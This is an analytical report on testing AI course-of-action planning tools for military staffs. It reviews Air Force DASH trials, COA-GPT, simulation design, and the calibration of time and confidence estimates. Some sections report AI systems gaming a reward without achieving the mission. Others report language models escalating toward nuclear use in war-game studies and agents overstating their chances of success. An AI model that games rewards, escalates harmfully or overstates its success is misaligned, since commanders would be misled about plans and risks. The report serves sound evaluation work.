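In DASH-1, a staff of US and Canadian personnel worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Air Force officials reported decisions seven times as fast, twice as many problems addressed and three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. They described the machines' errors as "on par" with human error. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the run without AI came first, or from an easier second scenario.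 The testers could have controlled for both by having half the staff start with the AI, as at Leavenworth, and by varying which scenario was done with it.

The task in DASH-2 was to find the best match between available weapon systems and assigned targets. Henley, writing for the Air Force in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools answered in less than ten seconds and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour. The official conclusion was again that the software was about as accurate as people.

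Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he told reporters the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. His remark and the official verdict of "on par" can both be true, because if the human teams also produced many unworkable plans, software could match them and still be wrong often. The verdict therefore means little until someone publishes the rate of unworkable plans.

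Published figures for the gain in speed vary widely. Claude said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three options and the software took about eight seconds to produce ten, which makes the software 120 times faster. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and got a factor of 400. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, spoke of recommendations that came 16 times faster. An evaluator who repeats any of these numbers should state which events marked the start and end of the timing.

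The count of 6,000 solutions is even harder to interpret. It averages about 300 per problem, and many may have been near-copies. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours to read all 300. The tools ranked their recommendations, so the validity of the top few would be more informative than the total number.

In one case, Henley adds, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is useful to the developer, but the higher rate is a forecast. A programmer who has seen which answers failed can often write a rule that fixes just those answers. Testers need to try the revised tool on new problems before they credit it with the higher rate.

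DASH-3, in September 2025, came closest to testing the kind of tool this report covers, because the software had to generate whole courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of those produced by people, and that people took around 19 minutes while the software took less than one.

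### How much weight the 97% can bear

A gap of 49 points is too large to dismiss, but it compares the best of several tools with people in general. Choosing the best tool after scoring them all overstates its validity rate. Seven teams built tools for DASH-3. If all seven tools had a true validity rate of 80% and the testers scored 30 options from each, the top score would average about 89% by luck alone. That would not explain the whole gap, but testers would need to score the winner on a new set of missions to get a fair figure. They could also publish the average for all the tools, or compare the best tool with the best human team.

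The number of options also matters, and Henley doesn't give it. If 29 of 30 options were valid, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 83% to 99%, compared with about 94% to 98% if 291 of 300 were valid. Both intervals would be wider if the options came from only a few problems, since one misunderstanding can make every option for that problem invalid.

The announcement also doesn't define "viable and tactically valid", or say who judged the options and whether they knew which ones came from software. A judge who accepts a sound idea with a minor scheduling fault will report a much higher rate of valid options than one who applies the strict rule, which would reject the resupply example for its double-booked truck. Officers at DASH-3 may have faced the same choice. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions"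 that gave her a good starting point. Whether such an output counts as valid depends on the rule the judge applies.

Weather is a particular worry because Claude gave it as the example of what went wrong in DASH-2. The DASH simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers in DASH-3 introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure may therefore be weak evidence about the kind of mistake Claude had described a few months earlier.

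The figure for the human planners needs as careful an interpretation as the software's. Ohlund gave most of the following caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put the participants under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved other services and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their normal networks and data.

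People and software received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents. The company behind the best tool then reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so its program could use them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational planning staffs.

Even with these caveats, the result is good evidence that at least one program, given carefully prepared data, could outdo hurried people on unfamiliar problems. It is weak evidence about how such a program would compare with a trained staff doing its usual job. The source is mainly an Air Force public affairs article about the Air Force's own programme, so an evaluator should ask for the underlying scores before relying on the result.

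An experiment at the US Army War College with staff officers from US Army Northern Command had less encouraging results. Language models could not calculate reliably or truly reason about geography, according to Military Strategy Magazine. The experiment involved a different level of planning from DASH-3, and a purpose-built tool with clean data may avoid those weaknesses. But a headquarters that buys a general-purpose language model can't assume it will perform like the DASH-3 winner.

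### What a validity rate means to the officer

Officers see a table of several options, so the chance that the table contains a bad one is higher than the error rate for a single option. If each option is valid with probability v, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one invalid option among n is:

1 − vⁿ

The table applies this to the rates from the Air Force trials, with 90% standing for the forecast after the change to the algorithm.

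| Validity rate | At least one of 3 invalid | All 3 invalid | At least one of 10 invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9% | under 0.01% | 26% |
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% | 65% |
| 70% | 66% | 3% | 97% |
| 48% | 89% | 14% | over 99% |

If 97% of options are valid, an officer who reads three tables of three options a day would see an invalid option about every four days. If 70% are valid, about two in three tables would contain at least one invalid option, and the officer would have to doubt every option.

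Errors are seldom fully independent. If a tool ignores cloud cover, all its options for a cloudy day may fail together. Fewer tables then contain an invalid option than the formula predicts, but an officer who gets such a table may have no usable option. Testers should therefore also count the tables with no valid option, because the formula assumes independent errors and makes these tables look very rare.

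The need for checking also changes the speed comparison. Suppose an expert takes two minutes to check each option, whoever wrote it. By Claude's figures, the staff would take 16 minutes to write three options and the expert six minutes to check them, 22 minutes in all. The software would write ten options in eight seconds, and checking them would take 20 minutes. Its 120-fold advantage would almost disappear, although the officer would have ten checked options instead of three. If the expert checked only the top three, the software's total would fall to just over six minutes, still less than a third of the staff's time.

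A useful timed trial would therefore measure the time until the commander has an option that has passed the check, including the time spent entering the mission, preparing the data and repairing faults. It should also report how many distinct valid options the tool and the human staff each produced by a fixed deadline.

### Later trials and the Thunderforge claim

The Air Force followed DASH with a larger experiment, MASH, which combined services from the earlier sprints. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week event in which operators tested these services on problems spanning several domains, such as air, space and cyber. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force saw faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. To compare these results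 with DASH-3, an evaluator would need the share of MASH options that were valid and the rule for judging validity.

In a more recent DASH event, a Space Force officer led a joint crew, and data was collected on the operators' workload. The event also used a government-owned program that lets competing tools run in one test environment, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. That program could make later comparisons much fairer, since testers could give every tool the same missions and rerun earlier missions after each software update.

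Scale AI is a contractor on Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that brings AI agents into planning at the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. The company advertises a 36% time saving in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that offers an e-book to readers who fill in a form. The page doesn't explain how the saving was measured.

The meaning of the number is also unclear, because the page says both that the tool will "compress" planning time by 36% and that it will let staffs plan 36% faster. A job that now takes ten hours would take 6.4 hours under the first claim and about 7.4 under the second. An evaluator should treat the figure as a vendor's claim until someone independent has timed comparable staffs, with and without the tool, on plans of equal quality.

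### Choosing a fair human baseline

A fair test compares a tool with the people who would otherwise do the work, under the conditions they would face. Harrell observed that division staffs often skip the analysis of their options, so a hurried staff can be a fair comparison. An untrained staff is fair only if the tool is meant for untrained users.

Designers can state the intended users in advance. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder (2002) built a planning tool called Weasel mainly for planners with two to five years of training, and possibly for experts with six or more. A tester can then recruit both groups and report their results separately. If the tool helps only the less experienced group, an average over all participants would hide that, and would depend on how many came from each group.

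It is harder to decide whether unfamiliar problems are fair. Edwards reports that Ohlund defends them because future conflicts will cut across air, space, sea, land and cyber operations. If officers really will face such problems without specialist help, the comparison is reasonable and the 48% from DASH-3 is a reason for concern about current staffs. But a joint headquarters would normally have the specialists that the DASH participants lacked. Testers can avoid the argument by including both familiar and unfamiliar missions and reporting a rate for each.

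Human staffs should also get the same preparation as the software. In DASH-3, participants often forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure, while the best programs retained all of it. An inexpensive, searchable reference sheet might have fixed much of that. Adding a third group, with the cleaned-up data and a good search function but no option generator, would show how much of the tool's advantage comes from generating options. If that group's validity rate rose from 48% to 80%, the best tool's lead would shrink from 49 points to 17, and the headquarters might buy the reference sheet first.

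## Playing the options out in simulation

Rule checkers and expert graders judge a plan as written, while a simulation shows what might happen to it when trucks break down, the weather turns or an opponent interferes. It is a software version of the war game in step 4 of the MDMP that testers can run hundreds of times.

### Running each option many times

Testers first fix the scenario, which for the resupply mission means the map, the trucks, the load, and the range of weather and breakdowns. They also fix how any opponent behaves, such as which roads it tries to close. Then they run each option many times, with new chance events in each run, and record every arrival time and cost.

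The full record matters because an average can hide failures. Option B might average 20 hours and still miss the 24-hour limit in 10 of 100 runs. Even with 100 runs, that rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%.

Comparing two options takes fewer runs if both face the same luck. Testers can give options B and C the same storm in run 1, the same clear day in run 2, and so on, then look at the difference in arrival time within each run. If σ is the standard deviation of each option's time and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the difference is:

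σ_B² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Bσ_C

With standard deviations of 4 hours and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls from 32 to 6.4, so testers need only a fifth as many runs for the same precision.

Testers also need a rule for what the simulated trucks do when the plan goes wrong. If a closed road leaves the convoy waiting until the run ends, plans that a driver could easily change will score too low.

### COA-GPT in StarCraft II

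The best-known test of this kind is now mainly of historical interest. Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, modified so that its units resembled the Army's. In the TigerClaw scenario, a force must cross a river by several bridges and take an objective on the far side.

COA-GPT received the mission and the terrain as text, plus a list of every unit and its position. A second version also received a map image. The language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, returned one command for each of the 16 friendly units, and each unit followed that command until the run ended. The game's built-in program controlled the opposing units, which held fixed positions except for one on a fixed patrol.

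The researchers tested the effect of user feedback by applying the same two instructions to every plan, one after the other, to keep the comparison consistent. The first changed what the aircraft did, and the second redistributed the other units.

The main measure was a game score. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each opposing unit it removed, and lost 10 for each unit that retreated over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The researchers also counted losses on both sides. They compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as many points as possible.

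Even without feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than all the learning agents. The version with the map image only matched them until it received feedback. COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds, whereas the strongest earlier agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The paper shows the average scores in charts and gives a figure for only one comparison, the 3.4% gap between the best COA-GPT version and the human expert, who had a higher average over 15 attempts.

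That gap is too small to interpret. The researchers ran five plans ten times each for every version of COA-GPT, but they note the game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly the same result. The 50 runs therefore provide little more information than five runs, one per plan. If σ is the standard deviation between plans, the standard error of the average is about 0.45σ, compared with 0.14σ for 50 independent results.

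The human also had an advantage unrelated to planning, because he or she controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout, while COA-GPT gave its commands once, at the start. The researchers suggest this as one reason COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the human and the learning agents did. A fairer test would have required the expert to write a plan at the start and give no further commands.

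Feedback raised the scores and made them vary less. Some of that improvement came from the people who wrote the two instructions, because they knew the scenario. Using the same instructions for every plan would also make the plans more alike, which may be why the scores varied less.

### Later systems

Goecks and Waytowich listed a more realistic opponent as future work. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built one in *IFPV*, along with a new plan generator. The generator divides the work among several language-model roles, and a rule checker sends faulty plans back for repair. In simulated air missions against the new opponent, the generator's plans succeeded in 61% of runs. Plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 49% and plans from Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 3%, so a headquarters can't assume that recent language models plan about equally well.

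The paper's headline figure, a 19.4% relative improvement in mission success over a single language model, comes from a different comparison, which used the researchers' simplest opponent. Success rose 14 percentage points, from 72% to 86%.

### When the generator exploits the simulator

A generator that chooses plans by their simulated results will tend to pick plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 routes would each actually take 20 hours, but the simulator misjudges their times by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 2 hours. For example, it may treat a muddy track as a paved road. The fastest-looking route will appear to take about 15 hours. More runs won't correct this, because the simulator makes the same errors in every run.

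Testers can check how much of the winning plan's lead came from simulator error by running the plan in a second simulator, preferably one that other people built from other data. If the two simulators' errors are independent, the plan will take about 20 hours in the second one, and the five-hour difference between the two results is due to error in the first.

The TigerClaw scenario already exists in two simulators. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes a version in OpSim, a military simulator. A learning agent there lost an average of 0.4 friendly units, compared with about 4 for a commander that followed fixed rules. An evaluator could translate COA-GPT's plans into OpSim's commands and check whether they rank in the same order there.

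A generator can also exploit the scoring. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an Army prototype in which a simulated squad learned by trial and error to defeat another squad in a model of a training village. After nearly four hours its average reward had levelled off at 7.75 points, which usually means that a program has learned what it can, but the squad had never achieved its task.

Corbett thinks the program probably settled too early on a route that was only locally good. His list of rewards suggests a more specific explanation, which is that the squad may have had little reason to finish the job. The squad gained 0.002 points for each decision that took it nearer the other squad and lost only 0.0008 for each that took it farther away. If it made one decision at each of the 5,000 steps in a run, it could gain 3 points by walking back and forth, and up to 10 by always edging closer. Complete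 success against ten opponents, with no losses, was worth about 9.5 points plus whatever the squad earned on the way. Only a recording of the squad's movements could confirm this explanation.

Corbett trained five versions with different settings. The squad inflicted no losses in four of them, and one of those four had the highest average reward. Testers should therefore record mission success separately from reward, and watch some of the highest-scoring runs.

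Corbett acknowledges that soldiers in the simulator can't take cover in buildings or send scouts ahead, and that the prototype doesn't use the simulator's weather. He argues that it can still help a leader estimate movement times. Testers should list any simulator's omissions and ask which options each one favours. Leaving out weather, for instance, favours option A, the flight, over option B.

### An opponent that adapts

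*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* describes the usual method, which is to play several friendly plans against the enemy's most likely plan, using models that follow fixed rules. A plan can succeed in such a test only because it faces one predictable opponent. If the simulated opponent always closes the main highway, a convoy on back roads will get through every time, whereas a real opponent would notice the trucks and close the back roads.

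Huang and colleagues show how much the choice of opponent can matter. They ran the same seven plans against three opponents. The first did not predict movements, the second used a language model to predict them, and the third used a language model that the team had trained to focus on the most important units. The table gives the share of runs in which each plan succeeded.

| Plan | No prediction | Ordinary prediction | Prediction focused on key units |
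|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 66.0% | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |

Plan 3 was the best against the first opponent, the worst against the second and tied for worst against the third. A tool that used only the first opponent would have ranked it first.

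The smaller differences may be due to chance. The paper's appendix gives 100 runs as the standard, but 100 runs can't produce a success rate of 53.3%. That rate would fit 8 successes in 15 runs, or 16 in 30. With 15 runs per plan, the gap between Plan 7 and the three worst plans in the last column would be only three successes. Plan 3's fall from 84% is harder to explain by chance.

A more sophisticated opponent isn't always harder to beat. In another comparison, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's plans for the easier scenario succeeded in 7% of runs against the simplest opponent but in 67% against the language model GLM-5. Huang and colleagues claim that their own opponent raised the average failure rate by 31.8%, but the rates in their tables give an increase of about 8% in one comparison and 39% in the other.

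Testers should test a plan against several automated opponents and then against a person. An experienced officer who knows the plan can play against it repeatedly and look for its weak point. Ten games are too few to estimate a success rate, but if the officer finds a good response to the plan in the third game, testers can program that response into the automated opponent and run the simulation 100 times.

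Some software already lets people take over roles in this way. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program for written war games in which a person can replace any of the language-model players. In one test, two models played the leaders of rival countries. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both were instructed to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of 20 when both were instructed to pursue their aims even if that meant war. The researchers caution against taking these rates literally. But changing one sentence about each leader changed the results greatly, so a test report should include the opponent's instructions in full.

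### What the score leaves out

In COA-GPT's game score, removing an opposing unit exactly offsets losing a friendly one. Few commanders would weigh the two equally. Giving friendly losses more weight would widen the human expert's lead, because the expert lost fewer units.

The effect on the comparison with the learning agents is less clear, since COA-GPT scored higher but lost more. Testers can work out how much the penalty for each loss would have to rise before the lead disappeared:

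extra penalty per loss = lead in points ÷ additional losses

One plan might score 20 points more than another but lose two more friendly units. If the score deducts 10 points for each unit lost, raising the deduction to 20 makes the plans tie, so a commander who values a friendly unit at more than twice what the score assumes should prefer the other plan. Testers can calculate this from saved results without rerunning the simulation, provided they kept the losses, times and costs as well as the total score.

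The rankings in *IFPV* may show the same problem. The paper also ranks seven plans by overall simulated performance, and Plan 7 comes last. If these are the same seven plans as in the table above, the last-ranked plan was also the one that succeeded most often against the strongest opponent. The overall score also counts losses, ammunition and departures from the planned route, which could explain the result, but a commander would want to know about it.

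*WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, criticises evaluations that rely mainly on tactical success and neglect legal and ethical limits. Testers should remove unlawful plans before scoring, as they would any other invalid option. If they only deducted 50 points, an unlawful plan could still win by being fast enough.

### Which way language models lean

Language models can write the plans in a simulation, play the opponent, or do both. A model that tends towards forceful or cautious choices can affect which options are proposed and how well they seem to do. Most of the research on this concerns political crises, which are very different from resupply.

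In the best-known early study, published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as countries' military or foreign-policy decision-makers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The paper also reports that Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models in 2025, and that better reasoning did not remove them.

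Those results don't show whether people would have behaved differently. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving a fictional US–China crisis to teams made up of 214 national security experts in total, and to language models simulating such teams. The experts' and models' responses agreed considerably overall but differed significantly in individual actions and strategy. These differences depended partly on which model the researchers used and on whether it simulated a discussion among the players before deciding.

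Later papers sometimes simplify this result. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive" than people. In their abstract, Lamparth and colleagues describe both the agreement and the differences, and do not say that models were uniformly more aggressive.

In Payne's own experiment, three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. The menu of actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. When the models de-escalated, they did so only by using less force.

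The game may have discouraged the language models from backing down, so the results don't show that they are unable to. Every game ended with a winner, so a player who conceded moved closer to losing. People didn't play the same games, so it's unknown whether they would have conceded more often.

Payne also found that GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. With a deadline, it escalated much more readily and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. An evaluator can isolate the effect of a deadline on a planning tool by keeping the scenario the same and adding a deadline that every option easily meets. If the ranking changes, the tool is reacting to the mention of a deadline.

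Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used far more questions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many variations, asked each question five times with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Two of the five possible answers were nuclear, so random choices would have been nuclear 40% of the time.

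The models rarely behaved consistently enough to be described by a single label. All five answers agreed in only 43% of the crisis prompts. Gemini declined to escalate more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often. Nearly every pair of models differed significantly in the crisis scenarios, but no pair did on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that is cautious in one kind of mission will be cautious in another.

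Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, but they have published the scenarios and responses so that others can check them. They point out that a difference between countries may be strategically sensible, and that their design can't show whether it is.

Even the language of the prompt can matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models were much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A multinational headquarters could run the same mission in each of its working languages and compare the tables.

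In a resupply tool, the equivalent of a bias towards escalation might be a tendency to recommend the fastest option whatever the mission needs. Testers can check for this by writing pairs of missions that differ in one fact, such as whether the supplies are urgent, and counting how often the top-ranked option changes when it should.

### What a win in simulation supports

If option B beats option C in simulation, testers have evidence that B is better in that scenario, against those opponents and by that scoring method, but they don't have a forecast of how the real convoy will do.

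The simulator can rank the options correctly even when its times are wrong, as in the earlier example of the 28-hour convoy. An error that lengthens every journey by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged, but an error that affects only one option can reverse it. If the simulator ignores traffic, it will underestimate the road journey more than the sea crossing. If it puts B at 20 hours and C at 30, traffic would have to delay B by more than 10 hours to reverse the order, and a tester can ask a driver who knows the road whether that is likely.

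Experts may also be able to rank plans without a simulation. When Huang and colleagues asked human experts to rank the seven plans they had simulated, the experts' order differed from the simulation's only in the top two, which were swapped. A language model's order differed more, though it put the same plan first as the simulation. Seven plans are too few to show that experts can replace simulation, and the agreement doesn't prove that either ranking is right. But a headquarters that already has good planners should check whether simulation results ever give them good reason to change their rankings.

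Neither the experts nor the simulator can establish that the convoy really takes 20 hours. For that, testers need records of actual journeys.

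## Testing the time, cost and confidence figures

Once testers have records of real journeys, they can compare the numbers in the table with what happened. They should save the tool's figures before the convoy leaves, so that nobody can adjust them later. They should also agree on what each figure covers. If the tool's "20 hours" includes loading but the depot's log starts when the first truck drives out, an accurate estimate will look too long. Cost figures can differ in the same way, since one accountant may include the drivers' pay and another only the fuel.

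### Single estimates

For a single figure such as "20 hours", the error is the actual value minus the estimate. A positive error means the trip took longer than the table showed. The average signed error shows whether the tool tends to estimate too high or too low. The average absolute error, which ignores the sign, shows how large a typical error is.

Suppose a tool estimates 20 hours for each of four convoys, and they take 26, 14, 26 and 14 hours. The average signed error is 0 and the average absolute error is 6. If all four had taken 24 hours, both averages would be 4. A developer could correct the errors in the second case by adding four hours to every estimate, but adding a constant would not reduce the average absolute error in the first.

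Errors in hours are hard to compare when trips differ in length, because a three-hour error is serious on a four-hour trip and minor on a 60-hour one. Testers can instead divide the larger of the estimated and actual times by the smaller. A result of 2 means the estimate was double or half the actual time. To average the ratios from n trips, testers multiply them together and take the nth root.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied this measure to three recent AI agents, which forecast their own running time on 222 computer tasks. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Fable 5.1. Most forecasts were too long. Sol overestimated by a factor of about 3 on average, so dividing its forecasts by three would remove much of its error. Astra and Fable overestimated by factors of only 1.4 and 1.3, so most of their error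 was scatter and would remain after such a correction.

An earlier experiment found a fault that matters more for a ranked table. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 was right only 18% of the time on pairs where the tasks' apparent complexity was misleading. Testers can write similar pairs for a planning tool, such as a short route over a mountain pass and a longer one by highway.

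Neither experiment involved convoys, and a model may be more accurate about trucks than about its own speed. The results are still a good reason to distrust a travel time that a language model wrote without calculating it.

### Ranges

Some tools give a range, such as "18 to 24 hours", with a stated confidence of 80%. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the predicted ranges, and it should be close to 80% for ranges given with 80% confidence.

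Suppose a tool's 80% ranges contain only 12 of 20 outcomes, when a calibrated tool's would contain 16 on average. The chance that a calibrated tool would do this badly or worse is:

Σ (k = 0 to 12) C(20, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.03

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k trips out of 20. A chance of 3% is fairly good evidence that the ranges are too narrow. A result of 14 out of 20 would be much weaker evidence, because a calibrated tool would do that badly about 20% of the time. The calculation assumes the trips are independent, and 20 convoys in the same week of storms would provide much less information than 20 independent trips.

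A tool could achieve perfect coverage by giving a range of 0 to 500 hours every time, so testers also have to look at width. The Winkler interval score combines coverage and width. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range, and lower is better. If a trip takes 28 hours, a range of 18 to 22 scores 4 + 10 × 6 = 64, while a range of 14 to 34 scores 20. If the trip takes 21 hours, the narrow range scores 4 and the wide one still scores 20. Averaged over many trips, the score favours narrow ranges that still contain the outcome about 80% of the time.

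Testers should also check each end of the range separately. *t₀* (2026), a paper on a forecasting model, points out that a range can have the right coverage even when both ends are off in the same direction. An officer who reads "18 to 24 hours" at 80% will probably assume a 10% chance of taking more than 24 hours. If 20% of trips take more than 24 hours and none take less than 18, coverage is exactly 80%, but convoys are late twice as often as the officer expects.

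Language models have tended to give ranges that are far too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found that models' 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time on questions that called for a rough numerical estimate. Giving the models data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models analysed data sets and gave 95% ranges for the size of various effects. Those ranges contained the true value 39% of the time.

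Ranges may also become less reliable as forecasts reach further ahead. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested how well models forecast events in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over hundreds of turns. The paper cites an analysis of forecasts of a civilisation's treasury. The treasury should have fallen below the model's stated 10th percentile 10% of the time, but it did so about half the time for forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead. A planning tool's ranges for a six-hour flight and a ten-day sealift therefore need separate coverage figures.

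Testers can often use past trips to correct ranges that are too narrow. For each of 99 past trips, they calculate how many hours each end of the range must move outwards to just include the actual time. The number is negative if the actual time was already well inside the range. They sort the 99 numbers and move both ends of every new range outwards by the 80th smallest. If new trips resemble the old ones, the adjusted ranges will contain at least 80% of outcomes. Epstein and colleagues used a form of this method, known as conformal prediction, to bring their 99% ranges up to 99% coverage. The correction fails if the new trips differ from the old ones, for example if the old trips were all in summer and the next one is in January.

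### Stated chances of success

A tool may also give a probability, such as a 90% chance that a convoy following option B arrives within the time limit. One late convoy can't show that the 90% was wrong, since about one in ten convoys given that figure would be late even if the tool were calibrated. Testers need many such predictions to compare the stated probabilities with how often convoys arrive on time.

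The usual measure is the Brier score. The score for each statement is (p − o)², where p is the probability the tool gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The tool's score is the average over all its statements, and lower is better. A 90% forecast that a convoy will arrive in time scores 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it doesn't. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

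A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares each model with a forecaster who always gives the event's overall frequency. If 90% of convoys arrive in time, forecasting 90% for every convoy gives a Brier score of 0.09. A tool that scores 0.10 on those convoys does worse than that constant forecast.

The Brier score combines several kinds of error, and a calibration table helps separate them. Testers group the statements by stated probability and count how many came true in each group. This fictional table covers 100 convoys.

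| Stated chance of arriving in time | Convoys | Arrived in time | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The tool is overconfident, most of all when it gives a 90% chance. Its Brier score is 0.25, no better than a constant forecast of 50%. A constant forecast of 64%, the overall share of convoys that arrived, would score better, at 0.23. The tool's forecasts still contain some information, because convoys given higher chances arrived more often. If it had given chances of 55%, 60% and 70% instead, its score would have been just under 0.23.

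Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the stated and actual shares, weighted by the number of statements in each group. Here it is 0.14, or 14 percentage points. Each group needs enough convoys for its result to be informative. With 50 convoys, the 95% interval for the 90% group's true share runs from 56% to 81%, well below 90%. With 20 convoys, the interval for the 50% group runs from 34% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the 50% figure is accurate.

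### How well language models' confidence matches their results

The closest evidence on how well a model can predict whether its plan will work comes from agents doing computer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models repair software in 100 tasks. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started, using only the task description. The tasks involved typing commands to set up systems or process data.

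| Model | Task | When the model gave its estimate | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repair | After reviewing the result | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repair | After reviewing the result | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repair | After reviewing the result | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Computer commands | Before starting | about 86% | 73% |
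| Tmax-9B | Computer commands | Before starting | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Computer commands | Before starting | about 80% | 42% |

Every model was overconfident, and the two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were much more overconfident than GLM-5.2. That matters to a headquarters that wants a small model it can run on its own computers without a network. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

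Even GLM-5.2's estimates may add little. Their Brier score was 0.21. If Suvarna and colleagues scored each attempt separately, an estimate of 73% for every task would have scored slightly better, at about 0.20.

Calibration also varies with task difficulty. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found them more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A tool that looks well calibrated on routine resupply may not be on an unusual mission, so testers should keep a separate calibration table for each type of mission.

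Agreement between models is weak evidence that their estimates are correct. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models for estimates before the work began. In 87% of the tasks, the models made the same prediction about whether the repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Testers can correct overconfidence by replacing each stated probability with the share of past predictions at that probability that came true. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, a larger reduction than instructing the reviewer to look for faults produced. But this correction can't separate good plans from bad ones. If the tool gives every option a 73% chance and the correction changes them all to 35%, the figures are better calibrated, but the officer still can't use them to choose between the options.

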